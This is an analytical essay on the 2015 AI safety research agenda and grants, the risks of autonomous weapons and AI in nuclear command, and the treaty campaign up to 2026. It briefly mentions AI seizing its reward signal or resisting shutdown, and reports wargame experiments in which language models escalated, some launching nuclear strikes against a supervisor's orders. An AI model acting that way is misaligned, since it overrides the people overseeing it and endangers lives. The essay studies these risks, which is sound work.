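|---|---|---|
| Verification: does the system meet its formal requirements? | Proving that a driverless car behaves correctly given what it knows | Proving the same of a system that repeatedly rewrites itself |
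| Validity: are the requirements the right ones? | A robot vacuum cleaner, told to collect as much dirt as possible, empties its container and collects the same dirt again | A system that has to learn human values, and might seize control of its own reward signal |
| Security: can anyone manipulate it? | Keeping intruders out | Containing a system that may itself be the attacker |
| Control: can people correct it once it is running? | Passing control between a person and an automated vehicle or weapon | Building a system that does not resist being switched off |

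These pairs are the document's best argument that the two concerns belong together. The vacuum cleaner and the AI that takes over its own reward signal both do literally what their designers asked for. But the long-term half has no section on economics or law, so the document connects present and future problems only in engineering.

Russell and colleagues wrote that few researchers could confidently call the chance of superhuman AI negligible, though they did not argue that it was likely. They recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. They thought a small chance of superhuman AI justified a modest investment in research, just as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance. The analogy supports spending something, but it does not show how much to take from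 other topics if money is short.

The research priorities document also quotes the 2009 panel in support. The quotation includes the panel's scepticism about an intelligence explosion and its call for more research, but an ellipsis replaces the panel's scepticism about large-scale loss of control, the danger discussed in that section of the document.

### Where the first grants went

Elon Musk announced a $10 million donation on 15 January. He said he gave it because he had seen so many leading AI researchers call safety important (Kumar, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, 2015). The plan from the start was to spend most of the money on technical research and the rest on fields such as economics, law and policy (CSER, 2015). Nearly 300 teams applied. The funder Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 because it thought good proposals would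 otherwise go unfunded (Open Philanthropy, *Future of Life Institute grant*, 2015).

The institute announced 37 grants in July. The list in Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) adds up to $6.7 million, a little less than the $7.1 million in its headline. Sorted by title and summary, which leaves room for argument about a few projects, the money divides like this:

| Kind of work | Grants | Total | Share |
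|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research on reliable, understandable or well-aligned AI | 24 | $3.83 million | 57% |
| Strategy, policy and forecasting, mostly for advanced AI | 4 | $1.77 million | 26% |
| Law, professional ethics and weapons | 4 | $0.56 million | 8% |
| Jobs, the economy and financial markets | 3 | $0.35 million | 5% |
| Training in rational thinking | 2 | $0.20 million | 3% |

The largest grant, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for a research centre on AI strategy. Heather Roff of the University of Denver received $136,918 to study meaningful human control of autonomous weapons, the only project with weapons in its title. No project title mentions privacy or discrimination. Five members of the 2009 panel, including Selman, received grants.

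Some of the technical projects addressed both concerns. Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University, who had sat on the panel, proposed methods for a system to detect situations its designers had not anticipated, act cautiously and ask a person for help. A driverless car needs this ability now, and Open Philanthropy valued the work because a more advanced system would need it too.

In other projects the overlap was mostly in vocabulary. Paul Christiano, then at Berkeley, also wrote about meaningful human control in his summary in the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*. He expected such control to become limiting and expensive as AI improved, so he proposed systems that do what a human operator would have done if involved. That might suit a capable assistant, but it would defeat the purpose of human control over weapons, because those who demand it want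 a person to actually make the decision.

One grant did aim to bring separate researchers together. Wendell Wallach of Yale received $180,000, less than 3% of the grant money, for three workshops on machines ranging from service robots to surveillance drones and autonomous weapons. According to the project summary in the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, people working on such problems were often unaware of related efforts in other fields.

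Open Philanthropy later reviewed the grants and found that they had led to 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees organised or attended. But it had become more worried that researchers could describe work they would have done anyway as AI safety. It also thought it would probably not have funded the six policy and strategy projects itself, though it had not examined them closely. Nobody seems to have checked whether researchers with different concerns began to work together.

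The priorities document had some influence on later research on existential risk. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), an agenda for preventing human extinction, presents many of its proposals as ways to pursue the 2015 priorities. It also connects the 2015 section on law and ethics to the question of how an AI system can serve several people or institutions at once.

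People with both kinds of concern signed the letter, but on the whole it did much less to bring their research together. The work they shared was in engineering, where researchers already had a common language, and the social questions received little money. The institute itself later sponsored separate letters that year on autonomous weapons, which drew more than 21,000 signatures, and on the digital economy, which drew about 1,050.

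The One Hundred Year Study kept both concerns on its agenda. Its third report appeared in November 2026 (Smith, 2026, *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*). Michael Wooldridge, who had signed the 2015 letter and received one of the grants, chaired the report's panel. But *Now, Later, and Lasting* (Horvitz, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024), by Horvitz and three other leaders of the study, had already described a "growing divide" between researchers who focused on the short term and those who focused on the long term. Its ten priorities ranged from fairness and jobs to catastrophic outcomes.

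## Whether autonomous weapons could cause a global catastrophe

The 2015 research priorities document includes the question of whether autonomous weapons might cause "accidental" wars, but no attempt to answer it. Researchers have since made three arguments for treating these weapons as a global danger. The first is that one person could use them to kill a great many people without an army. The second is that machines reacting to other machines could turn a small clash into a nuclear war. The third is that a treaty on these weapons would give governments practice for the harder task of controlling advanced AI.

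Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, put forward all three in an online post. He wrote it for people who worry about existential risk, because he had the impression that many of them thought autonomous weapons were unimportant. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, of CSER, examined scale and escalation in a chapter on military AI. They count an event as a global catastrophe if it kills at least a million people, across several regions, within a few years, so such an event could leave more than 99.9% of humanity alive.

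### Killing on a large scale without an army

An army needs a soldier to fire each rifle. Jones (2021), in *10 Reasons Why Autonomous Weapons Must be Stopped*, points out that autonomous weapons would remove this limit, because one person could launch hundreds or thousands of these weapons, which would then find their own targets.

Aguirre estimated the cost of a mass killing with small drones that each kill one person. He assumed that a factory could one day make them for $100 each and that half would fail, so each death would take two drones and cost $200. He doubled that to $400 to cover delivery, which brought the cost of 100,000 deaths to $40 million. He compared this with a nuclear weapon exploding over central San Francisco, which might kill 200,000 people but which a country could build only after spending billions on development.

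Stuart Russell put a similar case to diplomats at the UN in 2015. In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, he imagines a million such weapons in one shipping container, all sent out at once because none needs supervision. He calls the result "cheap, selective, scalable weapons of mass destruction". By "selective" he means that an attacker could kill all the men in a city, or everyone of one religion, and leave the buildings standing. Russell also worries that deaths from small drones could climb from ten to a thousand to a hundred thousand without crossing an obvious line into catastrophe, whereas everyone would notice the first nuclear explosion.

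Both versions assume that someone can make huge numbers of the weapons cheaply and bring them within range of a crowded place unnoticed, and that the weapons would still work when people run indoors and soldiers shoot back. If one drone in 20 killed someone instead of one in two, each death would cost $4,000, and 100,000 deaths would take two million drones.

Maas and colleagues doubt that swarms could kill a million people in the near future. They found that a swarm might offer little cost advantage to a state that already has other ways to kill on this scale. An American Minuteman missile with its three warheads costs about $48.5 million, and estimates for a North Korean warhead range from $18 million to $53 million. Swarms might appeal more to a government that cannot get nuclear material. They also judged that a terrorist group could hardly prepare such an attack undetected.

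Maas and colleagues' doubts about production have held up less well. They cited a 2019 forecast that armed forces worldwide would buy about 2,000 attack drones over the following decade, which the war in Ukraine soon made obsolete. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, note that both armies there have used loitering munitions in large numbers, and that 16 countries had at least 24 models between them. Maas and colleagues did allow that production could grow, noting that buyers already took about five million consumer drones a year and that the US Navy had discussed how to deal with an attack by up to a million drones. Delivery and defences now seem to limit a mass drone attack more than manufacturing does.

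On Aguirre's own figures, killing all eight billion people would take 16 billion drones, which would have to keep succeeding half the time while the survivors scattered and hid. Alexey Turchin, whose 2018 work Maas and colleagues cite, thought swarms could become a catastrophic risk only if drones became extremely cheap (perhaps less than $1 each), defences lagged behind, armed forces adopted swarms for attack, and more advanced AI arrived late. Even then, he did not expect swarms to threaten human existence, though he thought they could contribute to the collapse of civilisation in a long world war. The scale argument therefore supports fear of a new mass-casualty weapon, perhaps one as deadly as the Hiroshima bomb, but not fear of extinction.

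The chapter leaves open one case that may be more serious than an attack on a foreign city. A government could use autonomous weapons for repression or genocide inside its own borders, where it already controls the territory and its victims have few defences. Jones notes that face recognition makes more mistakes with women and people of colour, an everyday harm that could become lethal if weapons used face recognition to choose targets.

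### How a small clash could become a nuclear war

An army wants to know in advance what its weapons will do, but Aguirre argues that it also wants to hide this from the enemy, who could exploit predictable behaviour. Simple rules make a weapon easier for its own commanders to understand, but freedom to improvise makes it harder to beat. He expects competition to favour improvisation and speed, until the two sides' machines escalate a conflict by reacting to each other in ways nobody foresaw and too quickly for anyone to intervene.

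When two forces with autonomous weapons meet, neither commander can work out what the forces will do, because each side keeps its weapons' rules secret from the other. This holds even if each commander knows their own weapons' rules and can predict how those weapons would behave on their own. Jones cites a wargame by RAND, an American research organisation, in which the speed of autonomous systems caused unintended escalation. The wargame makes the mechanism more believable, but it doesn't show how often real forces would behave this way.

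*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) collects scenarios in which nearly everyone dies. In one, governments give AI control of millions of drones and program in which border violations will trigger a response. The response to one violation crosses another border and triggers a further response, and this continues until a global war has killed almost all humans. For this to happen, governments would have to automate their responses to every level of attack, including the most serious, and leave no commander able to stop the escalation.

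Aguirre tried to weigh the danger against the soldiers' lives that machines might save. Suppose that a war between human armies kills N soldiers, and that with probability Pn it leads to a nuclear war that kills M people. If machines replace the soldiers, the N deaths disappear, but the probability of nuclear war changes to Py. The expected deaths, meaning deaths weighted by their probability, are then:

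- with human soldiers: N + Pn·M
- with machines: Py·M

Fighting with machines causes more deaths on average than fighting with human soldiers when Py·M is greater than N + Pn·M, or equivalently when Py − Pn, the rise in the risk of nuclear war, is greater than N/M. If the human armies would lose 50,000 soldiers (N) and a nuclear war would kill a billion people (M), a rise of 0.005 percentage points, or one extra nuclear war for every 20,000 conflicts, would cancel out the soldiers' lives saved.

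The post gives the difference between the two cases as (Py − Pn)(M − N), but subtracting its two expressions gives (Py − Pn)·M − N. The printed formula would be correct if a war that stayed conventional killed N people whether or not machines did the fighting, in which case machines would save nobody. The two formulas give similar answers for a large rise in risk, but near the break-even point they give opposite answers about whether machines save lives overall. If the risk rose by 0.003 percentage points, the correct formula shows machines saving a net 20,000 lives, while the printed one shows them causing about 30,000 more deaths.

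The slip does not damage Aguirre's main point, which is that nuclear war would kill so many people that even a tiny rise in its probability outweighs the soldiers' lives that machines would save. But by the same arithmetic, if machines made nuclear war less likely by 0.005 percentage points, they would save another 50,000 lives on average. Nobody can measure changes this small, and the estimates Aguirre quotes for the chance of nuclear war over the next few decades range from 0.5% to 20%.

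The argument therefore depends on whether Py is higher than Pn, and critics who replied to the post doubted that it is. They argued that leaders have less reason to retaliate after a clash that destroys only machines than after one that kills soldiers. They also asked how a weapon could seem safe enough for governments to use freely and yet be so likely to start a larger war. Both can be true, since a leader may believe that each small attack is safe and eventually be wrong. But this shows only that the risk could rise. The calculation also assumes that machines would save every soldier, which overstates their benefit, and it leaves out civilians.

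Nuclear war would be a catastrophe, though it might not be an existential one. Maas and colleagues cite analyses in which humanity survives even if more than 90% of people die. Others reply that the survivors might still die out slowly or rebuild a much worse society.

### AI in and around nuclear command

Maas and colleagues think AI is much more likely to contribute to a global catastrophe through nuclear weapons than through swarms. They describe six ways this could happen:

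| Where AI comes in | How it could raise the risk of nuclear war |
|---|---|
| Nuclear command itself | Software authorises a launch or draws up the target list, and acts on a false alarm |
| Decisions under pressure | Faster warfare leaves leaders less time, even if they only believe that the enemy's AI is fast |
| Supporting systems | AI fails in a power grid, an intelligence database or the transport of warheads |
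| Information | False or confusing material misleads leaders, and a third country may have planted it |
| Cyberattack | Attackers use AI against nuclear command, or the victim mistakes a different intrusion for such an attack |
| The balance of forces | Naval drones track the submarines a country relies on to strike back, which tempts its rival to strike first |

Most of these don't require an autonomous weapon. A person deciding whether to launch can be disastrously wrong about what is happening, as Borning feared in the 1980s. The Soviet Union came close to automating the decision with a system called Perimeter. Once officers switched it on in a crisis, it could launch the country's missiles almost automatically if its sensors detected an attack and it lost contact with the Kremlin.

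Few governments now seem to want that. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear powers have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. AI may still influence what those humans see. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a Pentagon strategy for sharing data between all parts of the armed forces, with AI sorting and interpreting the data. One of the strategy's five lines of work is to connect this data sharing to nuclear command and communications.

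Several experiments have tested how language models respond when asked to make decisions in a crisis. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes one from 2024 in which five models ran eight imaginary countries. All five escalated to some degree, even from a neutral start. Peaceful actions were still more common than violent ones, as Fujimoto and Benz note, but most of the models occasionally took a violent or nuclear step. Fujimoto and Benz also cite a 2025 experiment that found similar behaviour in 12 newer models, including nuclear strikes launched against a supervisor's orders.

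Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn both players chose at the same time from a range of actions that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. These are the shares of games in which each model crossed a threshold:

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
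|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and only once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the simulation sometimes replaced a player's choice with a more extreme one, to represent accidents. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minor one to complete surrender. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games, but in every game with a deadline. This is worrying if AI also shortens the time leaders have to decide.

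Jensen and colleagues, from a Washington think tank and the company Scale AI, found much lower rates with a different method. They gave eight models 151 scenarios in many variants and collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers. In the escalation scenarios, models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, and nearly all of these were threats. Payne's percentages were bound to be higher because he counted whether a model crossed a threshold at any point in a long game. Jensen and colleagues' findings on consistency are more troubling. When they put the same question to a model five times, it gave the same answer every time for only 43% of the escalation prompts. An officer who asked such a system only once would not know that asking again might produce different advice.

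These experiments support the idea that AI advice could push leaders towards escalation, but they aren't evidence of how drones would behave. It is also hard to say whether the models are worse than people. Payne cites an earlier wargame about a crisis between the United States and China in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts. That comparison is directly relevant to whether Py exceeds Pn, but only where leaders follow the machine's advice.

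### What has happened in Ukraine

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) reports that most drones in Ukraine still have a human pilot, and warns against confusing partial autonomy with full autonomy. A drone that steers itself through the last part of its flight towards a target that a person has picked is not a fully autonomous weapon.

A few reports describe drones that choose their own targets. Сизов (2026), in *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищив український ШІ безпілотник*, reports what a Ukrainian developer, Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, told New Scientist about a trial near Bakhmut about two years earlier. He said the drones lost contact with their operators after entering a set area, then searched for targets and decided to strike. People later found destroyed vehicles and dead Russian soldiers there. The technology has not come into wide use.

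In the other case, on 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia hit a wall, and its wreckage killed three civilians. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), which relies on The New York Times, reports that Ukrainian investigators who examined the remains of this drone and others believe Russia is letting AI pick the final target. Both accounts come from one side of the war, and neither fully records what the software decided.

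These two accounts are good evidence that autonomous attacks have begun but poor evidence about escalation, because neither describes two autonomous forces provoking each other. Russia and Ukraine were also already fighting a full-scale war, so we can't tell from their use of drones whether such weapons make governments more willing to start one. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that battlefield incentives will remove humans from targeting completely. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that when a weapon worth thousands of dollars can reliably destroy one worth millions, old assumptions about deterrence and control of escalation no longer hold, even if the AI in the cheaper weapon is quite simple.

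### More frequent wars and restrictions on research

Simmons-Edler and colleagues worry less about a single disaster than about more frequent wars. For the sake of argument, they assume that autonomous weapons will respect military ethics and kill no more civilians than human soldiers do, though they doubt it. Even so, a government that sends machines loses fewer of its own people, so it faces less opposition at home when it invades a weaker country. The defenders, who can no longer deter it by killing its soldiers, may turn to terrorism or assassination. Small clashes between equal powers also become easier to start, and any of them could escalate. Better engineering would increase these risks, because more capable machines could replace more soldiers.

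As Simmons-Edler and colleagues say, this requires fewer assumptions than the fear of losing control of AGI. But it does assume that the prospect of casualties deters governments from going to war. The critics of Aguirre's post thought that governments go to war over national interests and that more precise weapons have not made them much more willing to fight. Aguirre responded by citing American drone strikes. These suggest that remote weapons make governments more willing to carry out isolated attacks, but not necessarily more willing to invade.

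If wars did become more frequent, Aguirre's calculation would change even if each war were no more likely to turn nuclear. Suppose the chance of a war turning nuclear is one in a thousand, and a nuclear war would kill a billion people. The expected death toll from escalation is then a million per war, on top of the 50,000 soldiers killed. Replacing soldiers with machines would prevent those 50,000 deaths, but a 5% increase in the number of wars would cancel the benefit.

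*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) sets out a serious reply from supporters of autonomous weapons. Machines do not feel the fear and anger that lead soldiers to commit war crimes, and they might apply the laws of war more consistently. If these weapons killed fewer innocent people, restricting them could itself be wrong. In *Issues in Science and Technology*, Russell objects that this assumes armies would use autonomous weapons much as they now use piloted drones. If precision halved the civilian deaths in each strike but governments ordered three times as many strikes, total civilian deaths would rise by half. He thinks both sides of the debate have paid too much attention to accuracy.

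Simmons-Edler and colleagues also fear that if national defence comes to depend on AI, governments may censor AI research, stop scientists from travelling and press universities into weapons work. The United States had already barred some Chinese researchers and restricted exports of advanced chips. They call such measures futile against autonomous weapons, because knowledge of machine learning has already spread worldwide and the weapons run on modest chips that the export rules do not cover. They cite Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist whom the United States expelled early in the Cold War and who then became the father of China's rocket programme.

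The paper recommends that governments keep people on the battlefield alongside the machines, agree on levels of autonomy and publish what their weapons can do. It also recommends that universities examine military funding as carefully as many already examine money from industry. The paper concedes one difficult exception: if an aggressive power built a machine army that nothing else could stop, other countries might have to build their own to deter it.

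### A treaty as practice for governing advanced AI

According to the argument from precedent, limiting autonomous weapons would help governments prepare to control AGI, even if the weapons themselves never killed millions. Aguirre compared the two because rivals race to build both, governments keep the work secret, and both may behave in ways their makers did not expect. Both are dangerous at first because they work badly, and later because they work well. To control AGI, hostile governments would have to accept limits on something they believe gives them power. Most international bodies that deal with AI leave out military uses to make agreement easier, so they gain no experience in negotiating such limits. Aguirre thought weapons were the best place to start, since most AI researchers and much of the public already opposed an arms race in them.

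Biological weapons offer an encouraging precedent. Russell recalls that American biologists and chemists warned President Johnson in 1966 that these weapons would become a cheap means of mass extermination. President Nixon renounced them in 1969 because he concluded that they would make the United States less safe, and an international ban followed. Russell hopes governments will reason similarly about small drones, which could also give weaker countries and armed groups a way to kill on a scale that only great powers can manage today.

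Fujimoto and Benz, of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, want AI researchers to learn from nuclear arms control, and worry that attention to superintelligence leaves immediate military dangers unaddressed. Their own example shows how hard the lesson will be to apply. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. No comparable test exists for AI, because researchers can't yet look inside a neural network and produce evidence of what it will do that all experts would accept. Private companies lead the development of AI, and the technology changes faster than diplomats can negotiate. Nuclear arms control has also weakened, since New START, which limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026.

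The same difficulty affects autonomous weapons, because an inspector can count drones but may not be able to tell by looking which ones wait for a person's order. Governing these weapons would therefore be realistic practice for governing AI, but it could easily fail. Some tools for governing AI also wouldn't work on weapons. Many proposals for controlling advanced AI rely on tracking the large amounts of computing power it needs, and *The LLM Mirage* points out that cheap, simple weapons escape such controls. Governments might learn to negotiate about AI without learning to verify that others comply.

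Critics also told Aguirre that nobody had drawn a clear line between autonomous weapons and others. A rule that keeps a human "in the loop" achieves little if that human presses a confirm button all day without understanding the machine's recommendations. Simmons-Edler and colleagues, who favour regulation, agree that "in the loop" is becoming meaningless. Aguirre replied that a rule can be worth having even if it is hard to write, and that armed forces will adopt some policy on these weapons whether or not anyone else helps to shape it. He would have started by banning small weapons designed to kill people, and left automatic missile defences alone.

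For people whose main fear is loss of control, the more important question is whether working on a weapons treaty is the best use of their time. A company may well build the first AGI, to do science or sell services, and a treaty between armed forces might then have little effect on it. Some critics also feared that a badly designed treaty would make governments less likely to trust AI researchers when they later ask for rules on advanced AI. Aguirre instead expected each agreement to make the next one easier. Neither side had much evidence, and the effect could depend on whether the treaty works or governments sign it and ignore it.

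A treaty on autonomous weapons would also have to be agreed before transformative AI arrives to serve as a precedent for governing it. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN since 2014. If the forecasts that put transformative AI less than ten years away are right, a treaty that takes another decade to negotiate would come too late.

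## The campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons, 2013 to 2026

The campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons began with the fear that machines would kill civilians by mistake. In February 2013 Human Rights Watch, an organisation that investigates atrocities, emailed the computer scientist Stuart Russell and asked him to support a ban on "killer robots". The organisation warned that robots might target children playing with toy guns, and would lack the compassion that can stop a soldier from killing civilians. Russell recalls in Issues in Science and Technology that the request puzzled him at first. He replied that computer scientists could perhaps start with a professional code of conduct against designing algorithms that can decide to kill people.

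The toy guns were the basis for a good legal argument. The laws of war forbid attacks on civilians, so they also forbid weapons that by their nature can't distinguish civilians from soldiers. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members meet in Geneva, restricts weapons that are indiscriminate or cause excessive injury. A 2013 UN report warned that autonomous weapons might be indiscriminate, and the CCW's members first discussed them in 2014.

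Russell now thinks this focus on accidents was a "strategic mistake". Supporters of a weapon can answer the objection that it hits the wrong people by promising a more accurate one, and American and British delegates did say that automation could make targeting more accurate. A weapon that never made mistakes would fully meet the objection, but it would also be well suited to killing everyone of a chosen religion. Still, the argument about accidents got governments talking, and a convention on conventional weapons might never have taken up the subject if campaigners had started with mass destruction.

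When Russell spoke to the CCW's members in 2015, he found that campaigners thought the weapons were much further off than engineers did. Human Rights Watch and a group of 20 Nobel Peace Prize winners expected them within 20 to 30 years, while his colleagues in robotics said 18 months at most. This reversed the usual view that humanitarians deal with the present and AI researchers worry about the distant future.

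Russell doubted that moral arguments would sway governments that distrust each other's morals, so he appealed to their self-interest by warning them about cheap weapons of mass destruction. The ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela liked his speech, but the Americans and British did not. Russell suspects the Americans and British wanted to keep their military superiority.

### The open letter of July 2015

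Supporters of a treaty then turned to their own profession, announcing an open letter at a leading AI conference in Buenos Aires on 28 July 2015. By Russell's count, 4,667 AI researchers and nearly 27,000 other people signed it. The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) calls for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". The proposed ban excludes cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones, because people choose their targets.

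The letter mainly argues that if one major power pushed ahead with autonomous weapons, others would follow, leading to an arms race. Because the weapons need no rare materials, they would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". It predicts that terrorists, dictators and warlords would eventually buy them on the black market and use them for assassinations or ethnic killing. The letter also appeals to researchers' professional interests by warning that AI weapons could tarnish the field and turn the public against it.

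The letter does not mention children with toy guns, loss of control over advanced AI or human extinction. People with any of these worries could sign it, as they had signed the institute's letter on research priorities in January. But this letter endorsed a particular policy, so it drew more specific objections.

In *On the Autonomy and Threat of "Killer Robots"* (2018), Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, Catherine Tessier and Thomas Powers went through the letter almost line by line. Ganascia chaired the ethics committee of the CNRS, a French research organisation; Tessier worked at a French aerospace laboratory; and Powers was a philosopher at the University of Delaware. They shared the signatories' unease but thought the letter had too little science behind it.

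Ganascia and colleagues doubted the letter's claim that the weapons were feasible "within years, not decades". Existing software could match large objects such as tanks against stored signatures, but it could not tell whether civilians were standing nearby. If people can't tell from photographs which children are soldiers and which are playing at war, they argued, nobody can train a machine to do so from the same photographs. Human Rights Watch had used almost the same example to show that the weapons would be dangerous, but Ganascia and colleagues used it to show that such difficulties might delay the weapons indefinitely.

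That conclusion follows only if armies wait for machines that can obey the law. Russell thought a weapon that worked 80% of the time would be good enough by military standards. Ganascia and colleagues themselves said that people who wage "dirty wars" may not care much about precision. They used this to question whether autonomous weapons would be especially useful for ethnic killing, but it is also a reason to expect someone to use crude ones.

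They also saw a contradiction in the letter. It predicted an arms race between major powers, which suggests expensive state programmes, but it also compared autonomous weapons to Kalashnikovs, which suggests cheap weapons for everyone. The nuclear arms race left only a few countries with the bomb. But they conceded that civilian companies were now ahead of military ones in information technology, which makes it easier for both predictions to come true. In 2017 a Turkish manufacturer revealed the Kargu, an armed drone whose current version is about the size of a dinner plate. Russell cites a UN report that Kargus "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating fighters in Libya in 2020. He interprets this as an autonomous attack, though the phrase leaves some doubt about what the software decided.

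Their objection to the letter's history is stronger. According to the letter, most chemists and biologists have no interest in building chemical or biological weapons. Ganascia and colleagues pointed out that German and French chemists developed many of the gases of the First World War, and that public horror led to the ban after armies had used them. If bans usually follow use, researchers who want to ban autonomous weapons before the first massacre are attempting something unusual. The biologists and chemists who warned President Johnson in 1966 are a more hopeful precedent.

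Ganascia and colleagues also considered the precautionary argument that a terrible enough disaster might justify a ban even if it were unlikely. They rejected it, citing Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, who remarked in a 2009 book that few people would give up fifty years of computing because of 1950s fears of a robot takeover. The comparison is unfair to the letter's signatories, who wanted to ban one class of weapon and carry on with the rest of AI.

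They also thought the demand was largely redundant because, by their account, the Pentagon had adopted a ten-year moratorium in 2012. Even if it had, a US policy would not bind other governments. They suspected from tensions in the demand's text that its drafters had negotiated over it, and they warned that it did not represent the views of all AI researchers.

### What *Slaughterbots* was meant to correct

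Newspapers kept illustrating stories about autonomous weapons with the robots from the *Terminator* films. Russell thought this misled people by making the weapons look like science fiction and by suggesting that the danger was Skynet, the films' military software, becoming conscious and turning on humanity. Ganascia and colleagues similarly objected to the phrase "killer robot", which they thought implied a machine that intends to kill.

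Russell responded with *Slaughterbots*, a short film he helped to make. In one storyline, the head of an arms company demonstrates a tiny quadcopter in a sales pitch. In the other, unknown attackers use such drones against the US Congress and against university students in several countries. The film is frightening because the drones do what someone has told them to do. They never rebel, although rebellion by machines is the kind of AI danger most closely associated with the Future of Life Institute, which paid for the film.

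The film premiered at the CCW meeting in November 2017 and soon had millions of views. Stills from it gradually replaced pictures of Terminators in news stories. Many of Russell's colleagues in AI mistook its fictional sales pitch for a real one. But the Russian ambassador angrily asked why the meeting was discussing science fiction and said such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years, much the same forecast that campaigners for a ban had been giving two years earlier.

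### Different reasons for the same rule

By 2026 the people asking for a treaty had at least five concerns. Some still feared that the weapons would make mistakes, while others objected even to a machine that makes none. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), said in NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) that it is wrong to let an algorithm determine who lives and dies, and that this is "not something that you can fix with better technology." Campaigners often call this an argument about dignity, because the machine treats a person as data to sort.

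Accountability is a separate concern. Human Rights Watch argues that when an autonomous weapon kills unlawfully, there may be nobody to hold responsible. Supporters of the weapons reply that the law can already punish the people who launch an attack, for criminal negligence if not for criminal intent. Hinds also says that the commander remains accountable, since nobody can put a machine on trial. The hard case is a commander who followed every procedure and could not have foreseen what the weapon would strike. A court might find neither criminal intent nor negligence, and the victims' families would then have nobody to hold responsible.

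The argument about bias brings the concerns of AI ethics into arms control. A 2025 Human Rights Watch report warned that autonomous weapons could discriminate against vulnerable populations, according to *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026). Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, treats race and gender as issues in their own right. The website that carries its *RevCon Press release Sat 21st* has separate pages on how the weapons could reinforce racial bias, on their gendered effects and on "digital dehumanisation". These are mostly warnings about what could happen, which are weaker evidence than a record of actual strikes would be.

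Campaigners against bias worry that the software will fail to recognise some people correctly. Better training data would reduce that danger, but it might increase the danger that drone swarms could identify and kill people by ethnicity. The table sets out roughly how the concerns differ.

| Concern | Would a more accurate weapon help? | The least that a treaty would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians hit by mistake | Yes | Set standards for testing and accuracy |
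| Dignity | No | Require a person to decide on each killing |
| Accountability | Partly | Put a named person who understands the weapon in charge of it |
| Racial and gender bias | Partly, but it could also help a persecutor | Ban weapons that select people by their characteristics |
| Mass destruction | No, it could make things worse | Ban small, cheap weapons that kill people |

A broad ban would satisfy nearly everyone in the table. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, called in November 2026 for a prohibition on autonomous weapons that target people and on systems that humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control. The ban on weapons that target people would do less for those who fear accidental escalation to nuclear war, because two fleets of robot ships could start a war without targeting people.

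A compromise would put more strain on the coalition. In late 2019 the physicist Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute invited supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons to his house in Boston. They considered banning only weapons below a minimum weight and explosive payload, much as the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 had banned exploding projectiles under 400 grams. Such a rule could prevent swarms of tiny killer drones and still let the major powers build autonomous tanks, submarines and fighter aircraft. Russell thought it would be better than nothing, but worried that adopting it would mean accepting the principle that machines may decide whom to kill. The rule would partly address concerns about mass destruction but offer almost nothing to people worried about dignity.

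### Twelve years of talks in Geneva

In *Do killer robots dream of eating sheep?*, Acheson (2017) reported from the CCW's November meeting that most states already considered a legally binding instrument the best option. But the CCW decides by consensus, so a single government can block any decision.

The United States has changed its proposals more than its reasons. Its working paper for the same meeting, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), calls the existing law of war a "robust and appropriate framework". Its 2018 submission, *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapon systems*, argues that such technology can reduce civilian casualties. AFP's *US proposes 'code of conduct' at UN for killer robots* (2021) describes an American offer of a non-binding code. By 2023 Washington had published voluntary principles for all military AI. According to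 Breaking Defense (2023), it feared that a treaty would hinder useful, even life-saving, technology in the countries that obeyed it.

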